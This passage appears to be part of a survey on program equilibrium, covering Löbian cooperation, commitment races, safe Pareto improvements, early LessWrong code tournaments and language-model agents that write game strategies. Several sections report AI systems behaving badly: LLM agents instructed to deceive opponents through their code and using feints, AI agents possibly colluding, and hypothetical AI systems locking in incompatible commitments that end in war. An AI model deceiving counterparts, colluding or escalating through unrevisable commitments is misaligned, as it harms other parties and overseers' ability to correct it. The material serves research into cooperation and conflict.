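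### How much transparency is enough?

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues built beliefs that give higher probability to programs similar to the actual opponent. They measured similarity either by behaviour (how often two programs act alike against the eight programs) or by code structure. The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the belief removes on average, so it runs from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

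The table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, to the nearest 0.01 tested.

| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural similarity and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at level 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling between programs. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level. Duclaux and colleagues worry that greater transparency could also help AI agents sustain unwanted collusion.

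The last row arises because, below full transparency, every belief gives all eight programs some probability. A program with a caution of 1 therefore defects if it would defect against at least one of them, and every program except CooperateBot would. No other program then rewards cooperation, so players do better to defect.

These thresholds depend on the caution rule as well as on the information available. At every level above 0, the actual opponent has the highest probability in the belief, so a program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would always be right and could act as it does under full transparency. The experiments therefore show how much evidence these cautious programs need, and other programs may need less.

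The choice of programs matters less under full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues repeated that analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs, and found three groups of equilibria with the same probabilities of mutual cooperation. All populations reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The ten-program set includes DupocTrollBot, which defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. Adding CIMCIC, which DupocTrollBot cooperates with, raised the share back to 100%.

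The results also depend on how DupocBot plays against DBot and EBot, which is undecided. The figures above assume that DupocBot can't find short enough proofs that the two cooperate with it, so it exploits both. If it can, it cooperates with both, and under full transparency there are five groups of equilibria instead of three. About 96% of populations then reach full cooperation, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends. High levels of partial transparency still lead to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. For more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels and disappear at higher ones.

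## Choosing among many equilibria, 2019 to 2026

According to the folk theorem for programs, almost any payoffs can arise in equilibrium, so players who can read each other's code still have to settle on the same equilibrium. Agreeing on one is easiest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the natural goal. But players with this goal may still write very different programs. CliqueBot fails when the programs differ, but Oesterheld showed in 2022 that several of the more robust programs all cooperate with each other.

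### Different programs that cooperate

Suppose Player 1 submits FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Player 2 submits Grounded FairBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Let $F$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates", and let $G$ be "Grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. If $G$ is provable, then $F$. This follows from FairBot's code.
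2. If $F$, then $G$, because Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
3. If $G$ is provable, then $G$, from lines 1 and 2.
4. $G$, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds a proof of $G$ and cooperates, and so does Grounded FairBot. Oesterheld explains that playing against Grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against Grounded FairBot, that implication is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

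The original PrudentBot checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot check only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot and Grounded FairBot cooperate when θ is at most 0.9, and PrudentBot defects when θ is higher.

Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough that defecting against Grounded FairBot gives no advantage. The result does not account for limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

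### Programs that insist

All four programs aim for the same outcome, but in the coordination game Player 1 prefers to match on A and Player 2 prefers to match on B. Suppose each player submits a program that insists on its owner's preferred outcome.

```
InsistentA(opponent's source code):
    return A

InsistentB(opponent's source code):
    return B
```

Player 1 plays A, Player 2 plays B, and both get 0. The players could instead write programs that give way to an insistent opponent.

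```
FlexibleA(opponent's source code):
    if opponent's source code = InsistentB:
        return B
    otherwise:
        return A
```

FlexibleB is the mirror image. The four possible matches have these payoffs.

| | Player 2: InsistentB | Player 2: FlexibleB |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: InsistentA** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1: FlexibleA** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Choosing a program is now another coordination game with the same payoffs, because each player wants the other to be the flexible one. A program can react to the opponent's code, but its owner must choose it without knowing what the opponent will submit. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 will be flexible with probability $p$, insisting yields $2p$ and being flexible yields $1-p$, so insisting is better when $p$ is above 1/3. If each player thinks the other will be flexible with probability 1/2, both insist and get 0.

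The two insistent programs aren't a program equilibrium, since either player would gain 1 by being flexible. The players fail because their beliefs about each other are wrong. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) make this point with similar programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They therefore assume only a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, which may be mistaken.

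### Proof-based programs in other games

Searching for proofs doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose Player 1's program plays B if PA proves that Player 2 plays B, and otherwise plays A. Player 2's program plays A if PA proves that Player 1 plays A, and otherwise plays B. We can evaluate the match by levels, as for modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At level 0 everything counts as provable, so both programs give way, with Player 1 playing B and Player 2 playing A. From level 1 onwards, neither program can prove that the other won't give way, so Player 1 plays A, Player 2 plays B, and both get 0. If each program instead gives way unless it can prove that the other will, the same calculation shows that both give way and again get 0.

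Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) extended modal agents to arbitrary games and showed that the resulting games sometimes have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, for any finite set of modal agents there is another that beats them all. The winning agent responds at each level to what its opponent did at the level below, and stops changing its move after some fixed level. Every modal agent's move eventually stops changing, so an agent that stops late enough beats the whole set. A player who chooses an agent at random puts almost all the probability on some finite set, so the other player can win almost every time. The two players can't both win almost every time, so there is no equilibrium.

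The problem disappears if the agents can randomise their moves. Mennen proved that every game with finitely many players and actions then has an equilibrium, assuming that the payoffs are algebraic numbers, which include all fractions. His agents can also improve on an equilibrium of the base game. Each agent plays its part in a better outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, agents that aim for the same better outcome reach it.

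But somebody still has to choose the target. In the coordination game, both players do better by matching on either A or B than in the mixed equilibrium, which gives them 2/3 each. If Player 1's agent aims for A and Player 2's for B, neither finds its proof, and both fall back on the mixed equilibrium.

Mennen also studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' combined payoff is highest when exactly one of them defects. They can reach that total in equilibrium, but only by choosing at random among agents of unlimited rank, which consult longer and longer chains of third parties. He left open whether every game has an equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for every player.

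### Commitment races

A player who expects the other to be flexible should insist on its preferred outcome, and so should commit as early and as visibly as possible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive could lead to disaster. He considered agents who choose only by expected consequences, whatever happened in the past. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

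Moving "first" here means committing with less knowledge of the other players. InsistentA moves first even if both players submit their programs at the same moment, because it ignores the opponent's code. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning about the other, and perhaps before thinking carefully. If both do so, they may make incompatible commitments.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

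One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards agents for committing before they have done this thinking. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its code. A reputation for resisting threats also protects people, but may protect powerful AI systems less. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

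*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until after making its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

Agents may make unconditional commitments even when revocable ones seem safer. Suppose two AI systems each demand 60% of a resource, but would withdraw the demand on discovering that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, notes in its 2026 research agenda that each system may make its demand unconditional in case the other exploits its willingness to withdraw by demanding more.

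### Making conflict less costly

Players who can't agree on an outcome may still agree to make disagreement less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both raise armies. The remaining game has the following payoffs.

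| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If neither had an army, each would get 1 for making the same demands, and the other payoffs would not change.

The countries could tell their representatives not to raise armies. But then a representative who cared about the real payoffs would always demand, since demanding would yield 1 more whatever the other did. Both countries would always get 1, and a country that had expected to get 2 because the other would back down would object. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also have the countries tell their representatives to treat conflicting demands as if they were worth −3. The representatives then face the same incentives as in the original game and should make the same demands,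 but the outcome they treat as worst is harmless.

| What the representatives do | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this one is safe because that holds however the representatives would have played the original game. In the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each representative demands with probability 1/4, and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75. War has probability 1/16, so changing its payoff from −3 to 1 raises the expected payoff to 1. Each country gains 4 if war was certain, and nothing if one side was always going to back down. The countries don't need to agree on which of these cases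 they are in.

The improvement depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They must ignore strictly dominated actions, such as going unarmed in the original game. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption could fail if the names influence the players, as when an option's name makes it stand out as the obvious choice.

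Each country can submit its instructions as a program: "If the other program is analogous to this one, have my representative play the new game. Otherwise, raise an army and demand the desert." A country that submits a different kind of program against this one gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the players can implement any safe Pareto improvement as a program equilibrium, provided each player would have received at least the individually rational minimum in the original game.

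Sometimes only one player has to change its instructions. Suppose a company fears that a blackmailer will threaten its factory. It could commit to responding to threats against a worthless statue exactly as it would to threats against the factory. If the statue is slightly easier to threaten, the blackmailer should threaten it instead, and if the company refuses to pay, it loses only the statue. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a goal like protecting the statue a surrogate goal.

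### Why players might still refuse

Making conflict less harmful may encourage players to demand more. The instruction to count conflict as −3 removes this incentive for the representatives, but their countries know that the real payoff is 1. Under the new instructions, a country's real payoff is exactly 1 higher if its representative demands, whatever the other representative does. Each country would therefore like to appoint a more aggressive representative than before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, players will only accept a safe Pareto improvement if doing so doesn't lead the others to demand more. It is still unclear exactly what the players would need to check.

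The justification for these improvements also has what Oesterheld has called a gap. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the new instructions are better than having the representatives play the original game, but that this doesn't show they are better than every other strategy. For example, a country that expects the other to give way might do better by committing to demand the desert.

### Token games and payments

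*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers how to choose which game others will play. For example, whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive \$5 each depends on how they would play Chicken. In some other cases, one game is better no matter how the players would choose among the equilibria.

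Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study token games. The players commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of tokens. Each player writes a token on a piece of paper, and they reveal the tokens together. The players don't need representatives with altered goals.

The main example is a game of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede in the original game because swerving is always better. Conceding is useful in the token game because the players can also commit to payments.

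| Tokens | Original payoffs | What the players do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives when choosing a token as they had when choosing whether to dare or swerve. No payoff falls, and most rise. The players could arrange a better result than −2 when both write "Dare", but that would make daring more attractive. For the same reason, the players can benefit from being able to commit to destroying some of their own gains.

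They can also sell the unused gains to an outsider. In the coordination game, for example, suppose each player writes A or B as a token. If the tokens match, they play that letter; otherwise, they both play A and give the outsider their combined payoff of 3. An outsider who expects the tokens to differ with probability 5/9, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to $\tfrac59 \times 3 = \tfrac53$ in advance. The players could split this equally, each getting 5/6 more whatever the tokens are. Only the outsider needs to estimate how often the tokens will differ, but the outsider also has to trust the players not to agree on them secretly.

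Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that arrangements with outsiders can produce a safe Pareto improvement in almost any game where the players' total payoff isn't constant. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid the need for representatives by letting programs renegotiate. In their example, two players choose among three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first player 3 and the second player 1, slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 gives each player 1. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0.

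Each program contains a default program and a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones. When two such programs meet, they do the following:

1. They work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
2. Each applies its own rule to that outcome.
3. If both rules give the same improvement, they play it. Otherwise, they play the default outcome.

If each default picks its owner's favourite slot, the players fail to meet and each gets 0. If both rules replace a failure to meet with slot 3, each player gets 1. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, the default plays as usual.

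Players may disagree about which improvement to accept, which gives them another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of improvements, and this set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome from the overlap, but never one that is worse for everybody than another outcome there. The sets need to depend on the other program because otherwise a player who adds a modest fallback to its set could cause the rule to choose that fallback over an outcome the player prefers.

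They prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have a best choice of programs that guarantees each of them at least the payoff from their least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each player gets at least 1, however stubborn the default programs are. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond this minimum, and slot 3 is inefficient, since slot 1 would give Player 1 more and Player 2 no less.

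The proof relies on offers that are safe to make. Suppose Player 1's program would accept a fallback that gives Player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2 could have had 1 by agreeing to slot 1, so the offer is no better for Player 2 than giving way completely. Player 1 therefore assumes that Player 2's program won't respond to the offer by becoming tougher. The theorem requires players to be certain of this and that programs which don't renegotiate won't treat a renegotiating program any worse than they would treat its default. It also assumes that players accept extra improvements when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff, that they know each other's payoffs, and that their programs can read each other exactly.

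The assumption about tougher responses is questionable. Without a fallback, Player 2 risks getting 0 by insisting on slot 2. With one, Player 2 gets at least 1, the same as from giving way, and so loses nothing by insisting. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published program can be exploited this way because it offers the fallback to every opponent that uses the same renegotiation procedure. A program could instead offer the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it. The group thinks this fix is probably straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally.

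The theorem also assumes that players commit independently of each other, which excludes the commitment races that Kokotajlo describes. A player who can commit first and let the other see the commitment may have different incentives. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need the independence assumption, but says it still has to check this more precisely.

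## Tournaments and language models that write the programs, 2013 to 2026

Researchers designed most of the programs in the earlier sections to demonstrate a point. In 2013 Alex Mennen invited readers of LessWrong to write programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Mennen (2013) reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that programs that moved at random took the top three places.

### The 2013 tournament

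Each of the 21 entrants submitted one function written in the programming language Scheme. Each function played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs against each of the other 20, but not against a copy of itself. In every match it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. A program that failed to answer scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector, so nobody could score more by running forever or by making an opponent do so. The highest scorer won half a bitcoin.

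An entrant would get 40 points from 20 matches of mutual cooperation and 20 points from mutual defection. The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39, and the average score was 29.4.

The tournament's top three programs ignored their opponents' code. Sy's program defected with probability 80%, and the other two each tossed a fair coin. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) cites this result as evidence that code analysis failed, but luck matters a lot when each pair plays only once. Three people submitted CooperateBot and scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program cooperated only once in 20 matches, though it would cooperate about four times on average.

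One reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and two other programs moved ahead of Sy's.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Defected in every match of the original tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected with probability 80% | 39 | 35.0 |
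| **BloodyShrimp** | Ran its opponent, with a trick to exploit programs that copied it | 34 | 34.4 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| **rpglover64** | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three entrants** | CooperateBot | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

The claim about the top three is true of the original result, but it is weak evidence that ignoring code was the best approach. The reruns don't show that careful analysis helped either, because the two best programs almost always defected and did well because many opponents failed to detect this.

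Quinn's program took advantage of a common test. The example entry in the tournament rules cooperated with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passed this test and then defected. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. The delay didn't raise Quinn's score, but it could make a rival lose a point, which is useful when only the top scorer wins a prize.

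selbram had intended to copy any opponent that simulated the program properly, and expected far more entrants to write such programs. Another reader checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot. Nobody submitted DefectBot, but it would probably have scored about as well as selbram's program. Someone who submitted CooperateBot could therefore have gained about ten points by switching to DefectBot, so the 21 programs were far from an equilibrium.

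Some programs were worse than the ideas behind them. One entrant wrote a variant of PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proofs, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against a copy of itself, but submitted it anyway.

The tournament measured average scores against one small field. A program could have run each opponent several times and defected if the answers varied, which would have lowered the random players' scores. Several entrants said they would have included such a check if they had expected so much randomness.

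### Simulation as a built-in tool

In a second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, the programs could no longer read each other's source code. Instead, the organiser supplied a function that ran the opponent from any chosen history of moves and stopped if it took too long. The programs, now written in Haskell, played matches of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. In each stage, every program played every other, and the lower-scoring half then dropped out.

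The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times with 11 programs. In 963 runs the same three programs reached the final, cooperated throughout and tied. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place overall, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. All three used simulation to find opponents that wouldn't punish defection, then exploited them. DefectBot never got past the first stage.

These programs could respond to past moves as well as to simulations, and past moves may explain most of the cooperation. SimHatingTitForTat, which never simulated another program, had the second-highest average score in the first stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well as his program.

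Simulation does add something near the end of a match. In an ordinary repeated game with a known last round, backward induction rules out cooperation. One participant described a program that avoids this problem:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either round, or the simulation takes too long, defect.
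3. Otherwise, cooperate.

Two copies of the program cooperate in all 100 rounds and get 300 points each. A player who plans to defect in the last round would get 302 against tit for tat, but this program detects the plan and defects first. A player who defects in round 98 gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the last two rounds. No definite plan of defection raises a player's score, because the program can punish a defection before it happens. Each copy runs a simulation only in round 98, and only of later rounds, so the copies don't simulate each other forever.

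This argument concerns equilibrium, but the tournament tested only which of 11 programs survived. Nearly all of them were deterministic, so its 1,000 runs mostly repeated the same matches and added little evidence about how the programs would do against other opponents. The elimination format also rewarded programs for hurting their rivals. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting against DavidMonRoBot just before the end of the final.

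### Can language models read a strategy?

Many people who might have entered the 2013 tournament didn't know Scheme, and others ran out of time. Language models can write programs much faster than people can. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner began by testing whether the models could understand strategies written as code.

Researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They then removed the comments and hid the names of the strategies, and finally scrambled all the names in the code.

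| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning first** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. They did worse on the 85 strategies that used randomness. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how well current models would do.

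The task is easier than the one programs face in a program game, because these strategies respond only to past moves. The model never has to predict a program that is predicting the model's own program. A correct answer also doesn't determine whether the model should cooperate. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against almost everyone else.

### Programs that language models wrote

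Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. In every stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a base game. Each program received its opponent's current source code and could also respond to moves during the rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the record of play.

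One base game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 tournament. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player collects one, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The agents had three kinds of instructions:

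- **Payoff maximisers** had to score as highly as possible.
- **Cooperative maximisers** had to do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- **Deceptive maximisers** could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

Each pairing played ten contests. Every type of agent generally did best against cooperative maximisers. The other two types exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents.

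GPT-4o classified the programs by comparing each one with the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the opponent's ideas. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints. One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game evaluated each of its possible moves against a greedy reply from the opponent and chose the move with the best result. It could therefore predict the opponent without running the opponent's code.

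The programs used each other's code less as the contests went on. The researchers measured this by tracing how far the opponent's source code affected each program's calculations. The effect was greatest in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the parts that analysed code and wrote shorter programs that, like tit for tat, respond to past moves.

Even so, the agents kept responding to each other. After the first stage, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But an agent that writes a program after reading the opponent's previous one hasn't seen the program it will play against. It is responding to a past move in a repeated game whose moves are programs. In a program equilibrium, by contrast, the submitted program responds to the opponent's current code, so a player who switches programs can be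 punished at once. The results are therefore better evidence about cooperation through repetition than through transparency. Researchers could separate the two by having the programs play a single round and keeping the agents from seeing earlier results.

### Which instructions spread?

To find out which types of agent would last, the researchers averaged the payoffs from every pairing and used the averages to simulate a population in which successful types spread. Duclaux and colleagues did the same with their eight programs.

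In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over every population that started out mixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative maximisers and populations of deceptive maximisers were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions rather than their behaviour, so deceptive maximisers may cooperate with each other much of the time if they write programs like tit for tat.

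*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* describes the stable populations as approximate program equilibria. The simulation is weak evidence for this, because it only tests whether one of the three types can displace another. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other program. A player facing tit for tat would gain by submitting a program that defects in the tenth round, but nobody searched for such programs systematically. The payoffs also come from one model and ten contests per pairing, so a different model or different wording might change which type wins.

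### A language model in place of exact analysis

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to improve a program against a particular opponent. Source code is much easier to read than a neural network's millions of parameters, which another network can't easily interpret. Exact analysis of every program is impossible, so the language model estimates what the opponent's code does and writes a program in response.

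1. Hold the opponent's program fixed and give its source code to the language model.
2. Have the model write a program that should do well against it.
3. Run the two programs together. Record the payoffs, and test the new program for errors.
4. Give the model this feedback in words, and have it revise the program.
5. Repeat the process for the other player.

The model can misread the opponent's code, but step 3 gives it a chance to correct the mistake.

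Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task in which players move around a grid. These tasks test whether programs can work together but do not test whether they can resist exploitation.

The method comes closer than a tournament to testing for equilibrium. If both players' programs stop changing, the model has failed to find a better reply for either player, though one may still exist.

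Improving each program in turn could also destroy cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Player 2 submits FairBot. Player 1's highest possible payoff is then 2, and CooperateBot is the simplest program that achieves it. FairBot earns no more than CooperateBot against this opponent, so a method that compares only those payoffs won't favor FairBot. But if Player 1 switches to CooperateBot, Player 2's best reply is DefectBot, and then Player 1 has to defect too.

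### Strategies in prose

Glass uses no programs. If a program would just send the opponent's code to a language model and act on the model's summary, the players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

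A player who receives $v$ units gets a payoff of $\ln(1+v)$, so the second 30 units are worth much less than the first 30. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43. If two players each take one turn as dictator, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 6.9 each if both share and 4.1 each if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.4 and the other gets 7.5. Cooperating gives the other player five times what the cooperator loses, compared with twice under the standard payoffs. This makes it easier for players to gain from conditional cooperation.

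In the first tournament, each of the nine strategies played dictator once with every strategy, including a copy of itself. The scores below are calculated from the model's 81 decisions.

| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | The recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | The recipient is cooperative, but not unconditionally | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
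| **Chivalry** | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | The recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | Copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | The recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
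| **Generous** | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

(The counts include each strategy's decision about its own copy.)

The conditional strategies all beat the unconditional ones. Glass also reports that both unconditional strategies are weakly dominated, meaning another strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Anti-exploiter weakly dominates Generous, and Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish.

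The top three are also the only conditional strategies that never shared with a strategy that took from them. Cooperation coalition, by contrast, took from four strategies that shared with it, including Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, so its high score came partly from exploiting cooperators. A test for whether an opponent seems kind didn't prevent this.

Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, which shares unconditionally, because unconditional sharing helps exploiters. Chivalry instead protects Generous by taking from anyone who would take from it. A player gains 0.68 by taking from one Generous player and loses 3.43 for each Chivalry player who responds, so exploiting Generous players yields a net gain only if they outnumber Chivalry players by more than five to one.

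The ranking depends on the mix of strategies. Seven of the nine were conditional, and Selfish would have done much better in a field of Generous players. The rules also banned secret handshakes, which ruled out strategies like CliqueBot. Some conclusions hold for any mix. Two players who both submit Mirror are in equilibrium as long as the model interprets Mirror correctly, because an opponent who takes from Mirror loses more than it gains. Two Selfish players are also in equilibrium.

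When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit their rule. Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, and a random exit does the same for two Grounded FairBots, but here the language model judged that the Mirrors should share. It also interpreted both players' documents, so different readings couldn't prevent cooperation. Glass also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same strategies, but each model still interpreted the documents for both players. Players who each used their own model might disagree about whether a strategy was cooperative.

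Small changes in wording affect a language model less than they affect CliqueBot, but the model can misunderstand a document. Glass points out that such mistakes hurt a strategy much more when they affect how others see it. A strategy loses 3.43 when a dictator wrongly takes from it, but only 0.68 when it wrongly shares.

Prose also has the disadvantage that someone can describe a cooperative strategy and then do something else, whereas a submitted program is the program that runs. The tournament doesn't test this, because the model carries out every document as written. Outside the tournament, players would need another way to hold each other to their descriptions.
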